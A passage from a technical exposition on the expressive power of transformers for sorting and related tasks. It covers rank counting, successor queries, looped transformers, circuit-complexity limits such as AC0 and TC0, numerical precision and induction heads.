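Unlike the other tasks, sorting hardly needed the second layer. Attention in the one-layer models was fairly uniform, and Weiss and colleagues concluded that these models had learned a form of bucket sort, which is the histogram method above. This is plausible, since 256 dimensions are more than enough to hold a count for each of the 100 symbols. But they inferred the mechanism from the attention patterns and did not test it by altering the network.

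These accuracies are per output token, so the difference between 99.0% and 99.8% is larger when whole lists are scored. If errors were independent, a 50-item list would be entirely correct about 61% of the time at 99.0% and 90% at 99.8%.

The attention patterns of the two-layer models did not match the rank program either. Weiss and colleagues trained another transformer with a penalty for attention that differed from the program's. It learned similar patterns and reached 99.0% accuracy on an alphabet of 52 symbols. A transformer can therefore learn the rank program when training penalizes other attention patterns, but good accuracy at the predicted size doesn't show that it has done so. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) also found that some trained sorting models with several layers need only their first attention layer.

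### Does sorting require more than n log n attention?

An ordinary attention head scores all n² pairs of positions, which takes a lot of computation for long inputs. Many designs reduce this computation by letting each position attend to only some of the others. Weiss and colleagues argued from their sorting program that any variant limited to about n log n operations must lose expressive power, because sorting requires at least that many.

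This doesn't follow. A lower bound of n log n doesn't rule out that n log n operations are enough, and merge sort uses only about n log n comparisons. But each comparison in merge sort depends on the results of earlier ones, while the pairs in a fixed attention pattern are all set in advance.

This makes a large difference. Gelles, Lotker and Mallmann-Trenn (2024), in *Sorting in One and Two Rounds using t-Comparators*, note that an algorithm with a single round of comparisons must compare all n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If it leaves out the pair 3 and 4 in the example list, the comparisons with 7 and 9 can't reveal which of the two comes first. More rounds help, but not enough. Brânzei, Paparas and Recker (2020), in *Searching, Sorting, and Cake Cutting in Rounds*, cite a result by Alon and Azar that sorting in k rounds takes at least on the order of

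n^(1 + 1/k) · (log n)^(1/k)

comparisons. For a million items and two rounds, ignoring constants, this is about 4.5 billion, while n log n is only 20 million. So if a transformer could only compare pairs of items, a fixed number of layers with n log n pairs each would indeed be too few. The reason is that the comparisons can't adapt, which the original argument doesn't mention.

But attention can do more than compare pairs. Suppose one hub position attends to the whole list and every other position attends to the hub. In the first layer, the hub computes a histogram of the digits. In the second, every position copies the histogram and uses it to compute its output. This sorts any list of digits with about 2n pairs. However, the histogram needs a coordinate for every possible item, so this doesn't fully answer Weiss and colleagues, whose program works for alphabets of any size.

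*Sliced ReLU attention* (Vialard and Boufadène, 2026) avoids that limitation by reducing each query and key to a single number and making the weight proportional to ReLU(query − key). Every query still interacts with every key, but the computation takes only about n log n operations because the computer sorts the numbers and then keeps running totals. For the query 7 and the keys 7, 3, 9, 4, the sum of the weights is (7 − 3) + (7 − 4) = 7. This equals 2 × 7 − (3 + 4), so for a given query the computer needs only the number of keys below it and their sum.

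Vialard and Boufadène prove that 2p(n + 1) − 1 layers of this attention are enough to turn any p lists of n different vectors into any p prescribed lists. We learn little about sorting from this alone, because the network treats the lists as separate cases, as in the 2019 universality theorem. For all 5,040 lists of four different digits, the bound is 50,399 layers.

A direct construction is far smaller. For whole numbers x and y,

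ReLU(x − y) − ReLU(x − y − 1)

is 1 if y is smaller than x and 0 otherwise. Two heads that divide their totals by n, as one variant of the mechanism does, can therefore compute each item's rank as a fraction of n. For the 7, the totals are 7 and 5, and (7 − 5)/4 is 2/4.

The same variant uses the weights ReLU(1 − |query − key|/b). If the query is an output place i/n, counted from zero, the key is a rank r/n, and b is 1/n, then the weight is 1 when i = r and 0 otherwise. A second layer can use these weights to fetch the items and output the sorted list divided by n. The two layers carry out the RASP program in about n log n operations, without one-hot codes for the items. This refutes the claim about operation counts, but only because the computer runs an ordinary sorting algorithm inside each layer.

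## Sorting and other procedures carried out one step at a time

The rank program makes all n selections at once. A language model can also sort by making one selection per token, because it reads back each token it writes before writing the next. If all items differ, one attention layer is enough. The model first writes the minimum. Each item it writes then serves as a successor query, and the answer is the next item in sorted order.

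### Successor queries

Awasthi and Gupta (2023), in *Improving Length-Generalization in Transformers via Task Hinting*, describe scores that do this for whole numbers from 1 to M. If the last token is x, every item y larger than x gets the score M − y + 1, and all other items get 0. If the last token is the separator that ends the input, every item y gets M − y + 1. With M = 9, the scores for the example list are:

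| Last token | Score of 7 | Score of 3 | Score of 9 | Score of 4 | Next token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separator | 3 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |

The last row has no winner, so the model also needs a rule for stopping.

The inverse temperature is 3 ln n, so each extra point multiplies an item's weight by n³, or 64 for this list. Items the model has already written remain visible but score 0. In the fourth row, the 9 shares the weight with seven positions that score 0 and still gets 64/71 of it, about 90%.

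This procedure is selection sort. Each of the n steps scores between n and 2n positions, for a total of about 1.5n² scores, which is of the same order as in the rank program. But a successor query only needs one position to score highest, not the equal weights that rank counting requires.

These scores need about M coordinates, because they jump at a different place for each x. With enough precision, two coordinates can replace them. The query (2^x, −4^x) and the key (2^(−y), 4^(−y)) give the score

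2^(x−y) − 4^(x−y),

which is zero for y = x, negative for smaller y, and positive for larger y, with its peak at y = x + 1. For x = 3, the 4 scores 0.25, the 7 scores 0.059 and the 9 scores 0.015. The separator can act as the number 0. However, the margin can be as small as about 2^(−M), so softmax would need β of order 2^M. That is feasible for digits but not for 32-bit numbers.

### Repeated items

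Given the list 7, 3, 9, 3, the successor scheme writes 3, 7, 9 and omits one of the 3s. Changing "larger than" to "at least as large as" doesn't fix this, because the model would then write 3 forever.

No choice of scores can fix this in a single layer without position encodings, as *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* points out. To see why, compare two moments in sorting two different lists, with a bar for the separator:

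```
3, 3, 9 | 3, 3       next token: 9
3, 3, 3, 9 | 3       next token: 3
```

Both sequences end in 3 and contain four 3s, one 9 and one separator. Without positional information, the output of a single layer depends only on the last token and on how often each token occurs, so it must be the same for both sequences, however many heads the layer has.

Awasthi and Gupta solve the problem with a second layer. The first layer marks each item with +1 if it comes before the separator and −1 if it comes after. In the second layer, one head attends to all copies of the last item and averages their marks. Another head makes the successor query, and its output is multiplied by a small factor ε. The model outputs the item with the largest total.

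Suppose the input is 7, 3, 9, 3. After the model writes the first 3, the marks of the 3s are +1, +1 and −1. Their average is 1/3, which is greater than ε, so the model writes 3 again. The average is then 0, so the model writes the successor, 7. This lets the model detect whether any copies remain without counting them.

The factor ε has to shrink as lists get longer. With c copies in the input and c − 1 in the output, the average is 1/(2c − 1), so ε must be below about 1/(2n). Awasthi and Gupta's proof leaves out the division by 2c − 1 and allows ε up to 1/2, which is too large even for two copies, but a smaller ε fixes the proof. The network has two heads per layer and a width of order M, and neither its depth nor its width depends on the length of the list.

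If the model can determine from positions that it is writing the i-th output, it can instead look up the item with rank i, using the tie-breaking rule from the rank program.

### Greedy coin change

A predecessor query, the mirror image of a successor query, returns the largest item that doesn't exceed a given number. Greedy coin change takes a set of coin values and a target amount, and consists of repeated predecessor queries. At each step, the model finds the largest coin that fits into the remaining amount, subtracts it and writes the new remainder. A coin of value y can score y if it fits and 0 otherwise, and the feed-forward layer can do the subtraction.

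With coins worth 7, 3, 9 and 4 and a target of 20, the model first picks 9 and writes the remainder, 11. It then picks 9 again and writes 2. No coin is worth 2 or less, so the procedure stops without paying the full amount. It misses the solution 9 + 7 + 4 = 20 because the method is greedy, not because of a limitation in the transformer.

Using the 9 twice isn't a problem here because the remainder contains everything the next step needs. In sorting, when there are duplicates, the last item written doesn't contain enough information to determine the next one.

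### What written steps add in general

A model's chain of thought is the tokens it writes and then reads back. In the 2023 paper that introduced the layer-norm hash, Merrill and Sabharwal also measure how a transformer's power depends on the number of these tokens.

| Written steps for an input of length n | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | At most TC0 |
| Order log n | At most what a computer with order log n bits of working memory can |
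| Order n | Every finite automaton, and at most what a computer with order n memory can |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly P, the problems solvable in polynomial time |

A finite automaton reads its input one symbol at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. A transformer can simulate it by writing the state after each symbol. For the parity of 1011, it would write odd, odd, even, odd. At each step, a head looks up the next input symbol, and the feed-forward layer computes the new state from that symbol and the last written state. Two layers can compute parity without writing intermediate states, but under a standard conjecture, there are automata that no transformer of fixed depth can simulate that way.

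The same idea works for a Turing machine, which reads and changes a tape. For each step of the machine, the transformer writes one token that records only the changes: the new state, the symbol written on the tape and the direction the head moves. Copying out the whole tape each time would take too many tokens. To read the tape, the transformer adds up the head's movements to find the current cell, then looks up the last symbol written there.

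The upper limits come from simulating the transformer on an ordinary computer. The computer has to store the t written tokens, but it can recompute everything else using about log n bits of working memory. With only log n written tokens, the total memory is still of order log n.

The constructions assume about log n bits of precision, along with the same average-hard attention and modified layer normalisation as the layer-norm hash. The Turing machine simulation also needs a mask that stops positions from attending to themselves. The upper limits also rely on the limited precision, but not on the other assumptions. None of the results show that training would find the constructions.

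A Turing machine is a poor model for sorting because it has to move along the tape to reach an item. A machine with a single tape needs at least on the order of n²/log n steps to sort n items, while a computer with direct access to its memory needs only about n log n. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (Li, Svete and colleagues, 2026) shows that transformers can directly simulate a computer with this kind of memory access. The chain of thought records memory addresses and their new values, and an attention head reads a cell by looking up the latest entry for its address. Each instruction takes about log n tokens, or log² n if the program uses multiplication.

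The basic construction has fixed precision but a width of order log² n. Two others have fixed width and precision that grows like log n. One writes vectors instead of tokens, and the other adds a recurrent layer, which processes the sequence one position at a time.

Merge sort on a million items would then take roughly half a billion tokens, ignoring constants. Sorting with successor queries takes only a million, because the model searches the whole list to produce each token. But the vocabulary has to contain every possible item.

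### How many steps it takes to find the k-th 1

Barceló, Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2025), in *Ehrenfeucht-Haussler Rank and Chain of Thought*, show that the number of chain-of-thought steps a one-layer transformer with unique hard attention needs equals the rank, a quantity that Ehrenfeucht and Haussler introduced in learning theory.

Suppose we want to compute some function of a hidden string by asking questions such as "Is the fifth symbol a 1?", and we pay only when the answer is yes. The Ehrenfeucht–Haussler rank of the function is the number of yes answers that the best strategy needs in the worst case. (This has nothing to do with the rank of an item in a list or the rank of a matrix.)

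For a given query, a hard-attention head's scores put every possible combination of position and symbol in order, and the head returns the first combination that occurs in the input. We could get the same result by asking whether each combination occurs, in that order, and stopping at the first yes, so one hard-attention step amounts to one yes answer. Finding the minimum therefore has rank 1. We ask whether any position holds a 1, then whether any holds a 2, and so on until the first yes.

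Conversely, Barceló and colleagues turn any questioning strategy into a transformer. The vector written at each step records how far the strategy has got, and the keys store the order of the next questions. The width can be very large because it grows with the number of situations the strategy can reach.

A transformer can find the k-th 1 in a string of bits by finding the first 1, then the first 1 after that, and so on. In 01101, three steps give positions 2, 3 and 5. Barceló and colleagues prove that one head can't do this in fewer than k steps if the string has at least k² + k bits.

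To prove this, suppose k − 1 steps were enough. At each step, let the head return the first combination in its order that is consistent with the earlier answers. These answers settle at most k − 1 bits, and every string with those bits gives the same output. The settled bits divide the rest of the string into at most k stretches, so one stretch has at least k + 1 free bits. We can set the free bits before this stretch to 0, and just enough bits at its start to 1 that exactly k − 1 ones precede the rest of the stretch. At least two free bits remain there, and either of the first two could be the k-th 1. The output would be the same in both cases, so it would be wrong in one.

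For any fixed number of heads, computing the answer still takes k steps once the string length n is large enough.

The bound also applies to lists of numbers. Replacing the bit at position i with i if it is a 1 and with n + i if it is a 0 turns a string of n bits into a list of n numbers. For example, 01101 becomes 6, 2, 3, 9, 5, and the third-smallest number, 5, is the position of the third 1. Finding the k-th smallest item with one head of this kind therefore takes k steps whenever n is at least k² + k. For a million items, this covers every k up to 999, and in that range no method using one such head is faster than successor queries.

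The limit depends on the model having only one layer and using hard attention. With uniform attention, one layer can count the 1s up to each position, and a second can look up the 1 where the count is k, so the model doesn't need to write out any steps.

### Feeding a block's output back into itself

A looped transformer repeats its computation by feeding the output vectors of a block of layers back into the same block. Every position can carry information into the next pass, and the input doesn't get longer because the model writes no tokens between passes.

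*Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (Giannou, Rajput and colleagues, 2023) uses this to build a computer. Some positions hold data, others hold a program's instructions, and the rest serve as a scratchpad. Every position carries its own address as a binary code of −1s and 1s. The scratchpad contains an instruction pointer, which is the address of the next instruction.

The computer has only one kind of instruction, SUBLEQ, which stands for "subtract and branch if less than or equal to zero". Each instruction consists of three addresses a, b and c. The computer subtracts the number at a from the number at b and stores the result at b. If the result is zero or negative, it goes to the instruction at c. Otherwise it goes to the next instruction. With unlimited memory, programs of these instructions can compute anything a computer can.

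Each pass through the block executes one instruction:

1. **Read.** A head compares the instruction pointer with all addresses and copies the matching instruction to the scratchpad. The network then fetches the numbers at a and b in the same way.
2. **Compute.** Feed-forward layers subtract one number from the other in binary.
3. **Write.** A head sends the result from the scratchpad to address b.
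4. **Branch.** A feed-forward layer adds 1 to the instruction pointer, and a switch chooses between this address and c.

In the read step, the head uses the same matrix for queries and keys, so the scratchpad matches itself as strongly as it matches the target. The head therefore returns the average of their contents. If the scratchpad holds 9 and the target holds 3, the head returns 6. The feed-forward layer doubles this and subtracts the scratchpad's old content, which gives the target's content, 2 × 6 − 9 = 3.

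The block has nine layers with two heads each. Its width is of order log n + N, where n is the number of positions and N is the number of bits per integer. A longer program needs more positions and more passes, but not more layers.

The program can compare the first two items of the example by subtracting 7 from 3. The result is −4, so the computer jumps to the instructions that swap the two items. The subtraction overwrites the 3, so a sorting program must make copies before subtracting.

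### Compiling whole programs

Later designs need fewer layers or offer more instructions. *ALTA* (2024) executes a SUBLEQ instruction in three layers and lets a program modify its own instructions, which the 2023 design doesn't allow.

*Loom* (Turkcan, 2026) runs programs written in a subset of C. Its looped block has eight layers and supports 22 kinds of instruction. The block is this small mostly because all instructions share a single subtraction layer. For addition, for example, an earlier layer changes the sign of one number before the subtraction. The standard version has a width of 155, 1,024 positions and 4.7 million weights, 99.9% of which are zero. The last layer rounds any stored bit within 0.1 of −1 or 1 to that exact value, so small softmax errors don't build up over many passes.

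A sorting program also needs to reach a memory cell whose address it has just computed. Writing to a computed position in an 81-item array takes four instructions if the instruction set includes one for this, and about 400 if it doesn't. Bubble sort swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order, which takes six comparisons and three swaps for 7, 3, 9, 4. Turkcan's bubble sort for eight items compiles to about 50 instructions, many of which run repeatedly. The number of passes through the transformer grows like n² for bubble sort and n log n for merge sort.

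Loom also has an instruction that searches memory for a value. Like any lookup without a tie-breaking rule, it fails if two cells match.

In Loom the program is part of the input. Turkcan also describes an interpreter by Christos Tzamos (2026) that runs programs by writing tokens. It has seven layers, a width of 36 and two-dimensional attention heads. Among two-dimensional keys, the highest-scoring one always lies on the boundary of the smallest convex shape that contains them all, so the computer can find it without scoring every key. The computation per step therefore grows only as log t, where t is the number of steps so far.

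Other projects put a processor inside an existing language model. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) lists several for the Qwen3.5 models, including one that executes instructions in parallel lanes. The paper's own method compiles a small trained network into extra layers of a host model. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) adds exact digital circuits to pretrained models without further training. When the circuits run as a separate sparse block, they increase the model's arithmetic by less than 0.06%. Putting a processor inside a model is most useful where the model isn't allowed to run outside code.

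Language models can also write weights themselves. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), they received a game's description and source code and produced the weights of a network that plays it. In one of these networks, only 815 of 20,486 weights were nonzero, and the units worked mostly as on/off switches. Ordinary programs written by the same models scored higher than these networks.

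### Comparing many pairs at once

A looped computer that executes one instruction per pass uses little of a transformer's parallelism, since every position could compare items at the same time. Positional attention, where the weights depend only on positions, is enough for these parallel comparisons.

Consider a block of two layers. In the first, positions 1 and 2 exchange items, as do 3 and 4, and so on. The feed-forward layer keeps the smaller item on the left and the larger on the right. The second layer does the same for positions 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on. The example list is sorted after one pass:

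```
Start:         7  3  9  4
First layer:   3  7  4  9
Second layer:  3  4  7  9
```

This is odd-even transposition sort, a standard parallel algorithm that sorts any list of n items in at most n/2 passes (rounded up). It handles duplicates without extra work, because swapping equal items changes nothing. Batcher's sorting networks also compare positions that are farther apart and need far fewer rounds, 210 for about a million items. But the pairs they compare change from round to round, so a looped block would also have to track the round.

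The table compares the resources needed to sort n whole numbers between 1 and M. Methods that use binary store each number in N bits. The widths for rank counting and successor queries are for one-hot codes.

| Method | Layers | Repetitions | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank counting | 2 | 1 pass | Order M + n |
| Successor queries, all items different | 1 | n written tokens | Order M |
| Successor queries, duplicates allowed | 2 | n written tokens | Order M |
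| Looped execution of bubble sort | 8 (Turkcan) or 9 (Giannou and colleagues) | Order n² passes | Order N + log n |
| Looped exchanges between neighbours | 2 | n/2 passes | Order log n with binary position codes |

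## How precision and the kind of attention decide whether sorting is possible

Rank counting sorts a list of any length in two layers, but only if an attention head can count. That ability depends on two modelling choices: whether attention picks one position or averages over several, and how many bits store each number. The effect of these choices can be made precise using circuit complexity, the study of what networks of logic gates can compute.

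### A small circuit of each kind

A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a list problem needs a family of circuits, one for each list length n. AC0 circuits use NOT gates, plus AND and OR gates that can take any number of inputs. Their depth, which is the longest path from an input to the output, must stay below a fixed limit for every n. The number of gates can grow no faster than a fixed power of n.

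Finding the smallest digit in a list is an AC0 problem. Suppose the input has one bit for each position and digit, which is 1 if the position holds that digit. For the list 7, 3, 9, 4, this circuit tests whether the minimum is 3:

```
any 0?   OR → 0 → NOT → 1 ──┐
any 1?   OR → 0 → NOT → 1 ──┤
any 2?   OR → 0 → NOT → 1 ──┼── AND → 1
any 3?   OR → 1 ────────────┘
```

A longer list only gives the OR gates more inputs. Ten such tests side by side find the minimum.

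TC0 adds majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. With a few constant inputs, a majority gate can test for any threshold. For example, to test for at least two 1s among five bits, we add two constant 1s and take the majority of all seven. One layer of such gates can sort bits. For 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, the outputs are:

| At least 5 ones | At least 4 | At least 3 | At least 2 | At least 1 |
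|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Read from left to right, they are the sorted list.

### Why unique hard attention can't sort

Anything that can sort an odd number of bits can also compute their majority, because the middle bit of the sorted list is 1 exactly when more than half of the bits are 1. For example, the middle bit of 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 is 1.

Finding a median is at least as hard as computing a majority, even when no numbers repeat. We can again encode the bits as different numbers, with i for a 0 at position i and n + i for a 1. The median is then greater than n exactly when most of the bits are 1s.

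Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved in the early 1980s that majority is not in AC0, by first showing that parity is not. If we fix most of the input bits at random, an AND gate with many inputs almost certainly receives a 0 and an OR gate with many inputs almost certainly receives a 1, so both become constant. Repeating this removes one layer after another, until the output no longer depends on every free bit. But parity always depends on every free bit, so it is not in AC0. If majority were in AC0, parity would be too, because majority gates can compute parity at a fixed depth by testing whether the number of 1s is exactly 1, exactly 3, and so on.

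Hao, Angluin and Frank (2022) prove in *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers* that AC0 circuits can simulate every transformer with unique hard attention and a fixed number of layers and heads. A hard-attention head copies one vector, so after L layers with H heads each, the vector at a position combines at most (H + 1)^L of the initial vectors, or four with two layers and one head. Describing the positions and symbols of those initial vectors takes at most c log n bits, where c is a constant. A table for any function of that many bits has at most n^c rows, and a circuit of depth 3 can store it. Such tables replace the scores and the feed-forward layers, whatever they compute.

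To select a position, the circuit compares all pairs of scores at once. For each position, one AND gate checks whether its score is at least as high as every other. Further gates pick the leftmost position that passes and copy its vector. With the scores −7, −3, −9, −4, this part of the circuit selects the second position, which is the argmin of 7, 3, 9, 4.

Together, these results imply that no transformer of this kind can sort lists of every length in a single pass. More precision, a wider feed-forward layer or better position embeddings wouldn't help. Such a transformer can't compute ranks either, because if we add the item 1/2 to a list of bits, the rank of 1/2 is the number of 0s. Writing the sorted list one item per token avoids the limit, because the number of passes then grows with the length of the list.

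Selecting a single item remains easy, because one head with the score −x returns the smallest digit exactly, whatever the length of the list. Finding the next larger digit takes one more layer each time, so k layers can find the k-th smallest distinct digit in the list. Hao and colleagues also show that two layers with one head can recognise palindromes, where each symbol has to match only one other.

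### Exactly the star-free languages

AC0 is only an upper limit for these transformers. *Logical Languages Accepted by Transformer Encoders with Hard Attention* (2023) shows that they can't solve some AC0 problems. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2024) identifies exactly which languages one version can recognise. In this version, each position attends only to positions on one side of it and never to itself. There are no position embeddings, and the last position outputs yes or no. The language a transformer recognises is the set of strings for which it outputs yes.

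A language is star-free if we can write an expression for it using symbols, union, concatenation and complement, but not the star, which stands for any number of repetitions. The strings ab, abab, ababab and so on form a star-free language because we can describe them without the star, as the nonempty strings of a's and b's that don't start with b, end with a, or contain aa or bb. The even-length strings of a's have no star-free expression.

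The sorted lists of digits are also a star-free language, because a list is sorted unless some digit comes before a smaller one. A transformer with unique hard attention can therefore check whether a list of any length is sorted, even though it can't sort one. In the first layer, each position attends to the largest earlier digit and compares it with its own. In the second, a head checks whether the earlier digit was larger at any position.

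In this setting, we can prove more simply that majority is impossible. Every star-free language has a finite automaton that recognises it. If the automaton has S states, two strings of 1s with different lengths between 0 and S must leave it in the same state. We can then append the same number of 0s to both strings so that 1s are a majority in only one, but the automaton gives the same answer for both.

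Position embeddings enlarge the class. With sinusoidal embeddings that take rational values, it becomes all regular languages (those that some finite automaton recognises) in AC0. This includes the language of even-length strings of a's but still excludes majority.

### How averaging makes counting possible

Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith (2021), in *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits*, compute majority with one uniform attention head. On the input 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, the head returns 0.6 as the share of 1s and 0.4 as the share of 0s, and the next step compares them. Average-hard attention and softmax both produce these averages when all scores are equal. The two shares can differ by as little as 1/n, so the precision has to grow like log n, and with that precision the rank program can also count.

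Hao and colleagues' simulation doesn't work for averages, because a head can average over any subset of positions and there are exponentially many subsets. Merrill and colleagues replace one step of it, using threshold gates to compute the sum, so the whole simulation is in TC0. If each of n numbers has about log n bits, then so does their sum, and the lookup tables for the feed-forward layers remain small enough. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the limit to softmax attention with about log n bits, and adds the condition that a fast algorithm can describe the circuit for each input length.

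Sorting lies within this limit, because a TC0 circuit can carry out the rank program. It compares all pairs of items at once, which doesn't even need majority gates, and then uses threshold gates to count how many items are smaller than each one. (The circuit alone doesn't prove that transformers can sort, since TC0 is an upper limit on them. The proof is the rank program itself.)

Theorists also have to set an upper limit on precision. Suppose numbers can be fractions with any denominator, and position i holds 1 divided by the i-th prime if its bit is 1, and 0 otherwise. For the bits 1, 0, 1, the sum is 1/2 + 1/5 = 7/10. Since 10 = 2 × 5, we can tell from the sum alone that the 1s are at positions 1 and 3. Merrill and colleagues show that one layer could then recognise any language, including uncomputable ones, if the feed-forward step can be an arbitrary function. They rule this out by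 allowing only denominators that are powers of 2, as in computer arithmetic.

### What remains at fixed precision

At fixed precision, the weights of a uniform head round to zero once the list is long enough, so only a limited number of positions can share the attention. Li and Cotterell (2025) show in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* that fixed-precision softmax transformers, again with strict masking and no position encodings, recognise exactly the languages of partially ordered automata. These automata never return to a state once they have left it.

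Finding the smallest digit is still possible, because the automaton's state can be the smallest digit so far, which never increases. Checking whether a list is sorted is also possible, because the last digit read never decreases until the check fails. Recognising abab… is impossible because the automaton has to alternate between two states. Fixed-precision softmax attention is therefore weaker than unique hard attention in this setting.

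Even finding the minimum requires enough precision, because copies of the smallest item share the attention weight. If the smallest item is 3 and it appears a thousand times, each copy should get a weight of 0.001. If these weights round to zero, the head gives no weight to any of the 3s.

Li and Cotterell solve this with a second layer. Let N be the largest number of positions that can share the attention weight without each share rounding to zero. At each position, the first layer detects earlier 3s if there are between 1 and N of them. Among the 3s, only the second to the (N + 1)-th meet this condition, so a list of any length has at most N such 3s. The second layer can therefore detect them from any later position. This covers every position after two or more 3s, and the first layer already covers those after only one. Repeating this for every digit gives the minimum.

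A wider network can do more, but it still can't count arbitrarily high. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) studies transformers with up to polynomially many filler tokens added to the end of an input of length n. Without this padding, an attention head scores only about n² pairs of tokens, while an AC0 circuit might have n⁵ gates. Padding can add enough tokens to give each gate its own.

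With a fixed number of layers, padded transformers can solve exactly the problems in AC0 if their precision is fixed, and exactly those in TC0 if it grows like log n. This holds for both softmax and average-hard attention, provided that the width times the precision is at least of order log n, enough to tell n positions apart, and that an algorithm with very little memory can generate the weights for each input length.

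Precision beyond order log n adds nothing. Extra width can't make up for fixed precision, because even if the width grows as a power of n, each coordinate of a head's output is a rounded average with only a few possible values, so the exact count is lost. These upper limits also apply to transformers without padding.

Kolaitis and Sengupta's August 2026 survey organises the known limits by kind of attention and by precision. The last two columns of the table add what the constructions above imply for digits.

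| Attention | Precision | Upper limit | Minimum at every length | Sorting at every length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique hard | Any | AC0 | Yes | No |
| Average-hard or softmax | Fixed | AC0 | Yes | No |
| Average-hard or softmax | Order log n | TC0 | Yes | Yes |

According to the survey, letting a softmax transformer write about log n intermediate tokens doesn't raise either of its limits. But Svete and colleagues show that about log n passes through the same layers take a padded fixed-precision transformer from AC0 to AC1, the class of circuits whose depth grows like log n. AC1 contains TC0, which includes sorting, so such a transformer can sort.

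### Do results about all lengths apply to real models?

A real transformer has fixed precision and a limited context window, for example 256,000 tokens. Its fixed precision puts it in the second row of the table, where sorting lists of all lengths is impossible. But a limited context window allows only finitely many inputs, and a large enough circuit of depth 3 can compute any function of them. It's therefore fair to object that we can't tell from these classes whether a particular model can sort a thousand numbers.

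Putting numbers into the proof for hard attention makes the objection look even stronger. Håstad showed in 1986 that a circuit of depth d needs about 2^(n^(1/(d − 1))) gates to compute parity, ignoring constants, and the bound for majority has the same form. Hao and colleagues' simulation has a depth of 11 for each transformer layer and 3 for the output, or 25 for two layers. For a million bits, n^(1/24) is only 1.8, so the bound rules out only circuits with about three gates or fewer and places no useful limit on a two-layer transformer at that length.

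Arguments about transformers themselves, rather than circuits, can apply to much shorter lists. One example is the earlier proof that one layer with a single hard-attention head needs k written steps to find the k-th smallest item once the list has k² + k items. One step is therefore too few to find the second-smallest of six items.

In practice, the model's number format limits how long a list softmax attention can handle, because neighbouring counts eventually round to the same value. A single coordinate that stores the rank as a fraction of the list length n needs about log₂ n significant binary digits.

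| Format | Significant binary digits | Longest list with distinguishable ranks |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 8 | About 256 |
| 16-bit half precision | 11 | About 2,000 |
| 32-bit single precision | 24 | About 17 million |

A model with 32-bit arithmetic thus has enough precision to count in any list that fits in its context window. In a 16-bit model, rounding can affect lists of ordinary length, though the model could spread a count over several coordinates. Both formats are also better at storing small numbers than the fixed-point arithmetic in Svete and colleagues' proofs, and they caution that their upper limits may not carry over to floating-point numbers. For example, 16-bit half precision can store 1/1024 exactly.

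Experiments answer the objection more directly, because theories about all lengths have predicted how trained models behave on inputs somewhat longer than their training data. Li and Cotterell trained transformers on a range of formal languages. On longer strings, the models were always right for the languages that transformers can recognise according to the theory, and made errors for the others with every learning rate and random seed tested. In 2026, they extended the theory to models in which some heads see only a short window of preceding tokens. The extended theory predicts that these models can recognise more languages, and experiments again matched the prediction.

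Transformers do better on majority than the fixed-precision theory suggests. Merrill and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on strings that averaged about 50 bits, and the models generalised to strings that averaged up to 250. The best models had no position embeddings. Transformers with unique hard attention or fixed precision cannot compute majority on strings of unlimited length, but 250 bits is far too short for rounding to matter in 32-bit arithmetic.

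Softmax transformers can compute parity in principle, but Strobl and colleagues report that trained ones learn majority and not parity. Yang and colleagues cite this as a reason to take unique hard attention seriously as a model of real transformers, since it can't compute parity either. Majority is more relevant to sorting, because an element's rank is a count of the elements that come before it in sorted order.

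The limits on precision apply to the numbers a model computes, not necessarily to its weights. In Svete and colleagues' constructions, only the computed values need growing precision. Storing the weights in fewer bits, as many deployed models do to save memory, therefore doesn't by itself prevent a model from counting.

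## Selections that depend on earlier selections

Suppose each item in a list points to a position in the list, and the task is to find the smallest item and return what it points to. In 7, 3, 9, 4, the smallest item is 3 and position 3 holds a 9, so the answer is 9. One head can find the 3, and another can look up position 3 if its query already specifies that position. But a single layer can't use the result of the first search in the second, because it computes all its queries from its input vectors. Adding more heads doesn't help, since every head in the layer uses the same input vectors.

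Two layers are enough. In the first, a head at the last position gives each item x the score −x and, with β = 6 as before, returns 3.0025. The second layer uses this number as the target position in the parabola lookup and, with β = 10, returns 8.9995. The first layer's small error doesn't change which item the second layer selects, because 3.0025 is still far closer to 3 than to any other position.

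The two steps can also happen in the opposite order. In the first layer, every position fetches the item it points to. A head in the second layer then finds the smallest item and returns what that position fetched. With a causal mask, this works only for pointers to earlier positions, so it fails here because the 3 points forward.

A single layer can still do the task if it is wide enough to copy the whole list to the last position, so the one-layer lower bounds are on the layer's size.

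### The induction task

The best-known task of this kind is to find the most recent earlier copy of the current token and return the token that followed it. For the sequence 7, 3, 9, 4, 3, the answer is 9. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues described attention heads that do this in language models and named them induction heads.

The standard solution has two layers with one head each. In the first layer, every position copies the token before it, so the position of the 9 now also holds a 3. In the second, the last position uses its own 3 as a query against the copied tokens and returns the 9. If several copied tokens match, a small bonus for later positions selects the latest one. The number of coordinates stays fixed and the precision grows like log n, provided there are at most n different tokens.

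Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, prove that one layer needs far more, because the number of heads times the dimension times the number of bits must grow in proportion to n. Their proof turns the layer into a way for Alice to send Bob a message. Alice holds k bits, and Bob wants to know one of them. Only Alice may send a message, and she doesn't know which bit Bob wants. She must send at least k bits, because with fewer, two different strings would produce the same message, and Bob would get the wrong answer for one of them at any position where they differ.

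Suppose Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1, 1 and Bob wants the third. They write the input together:

```
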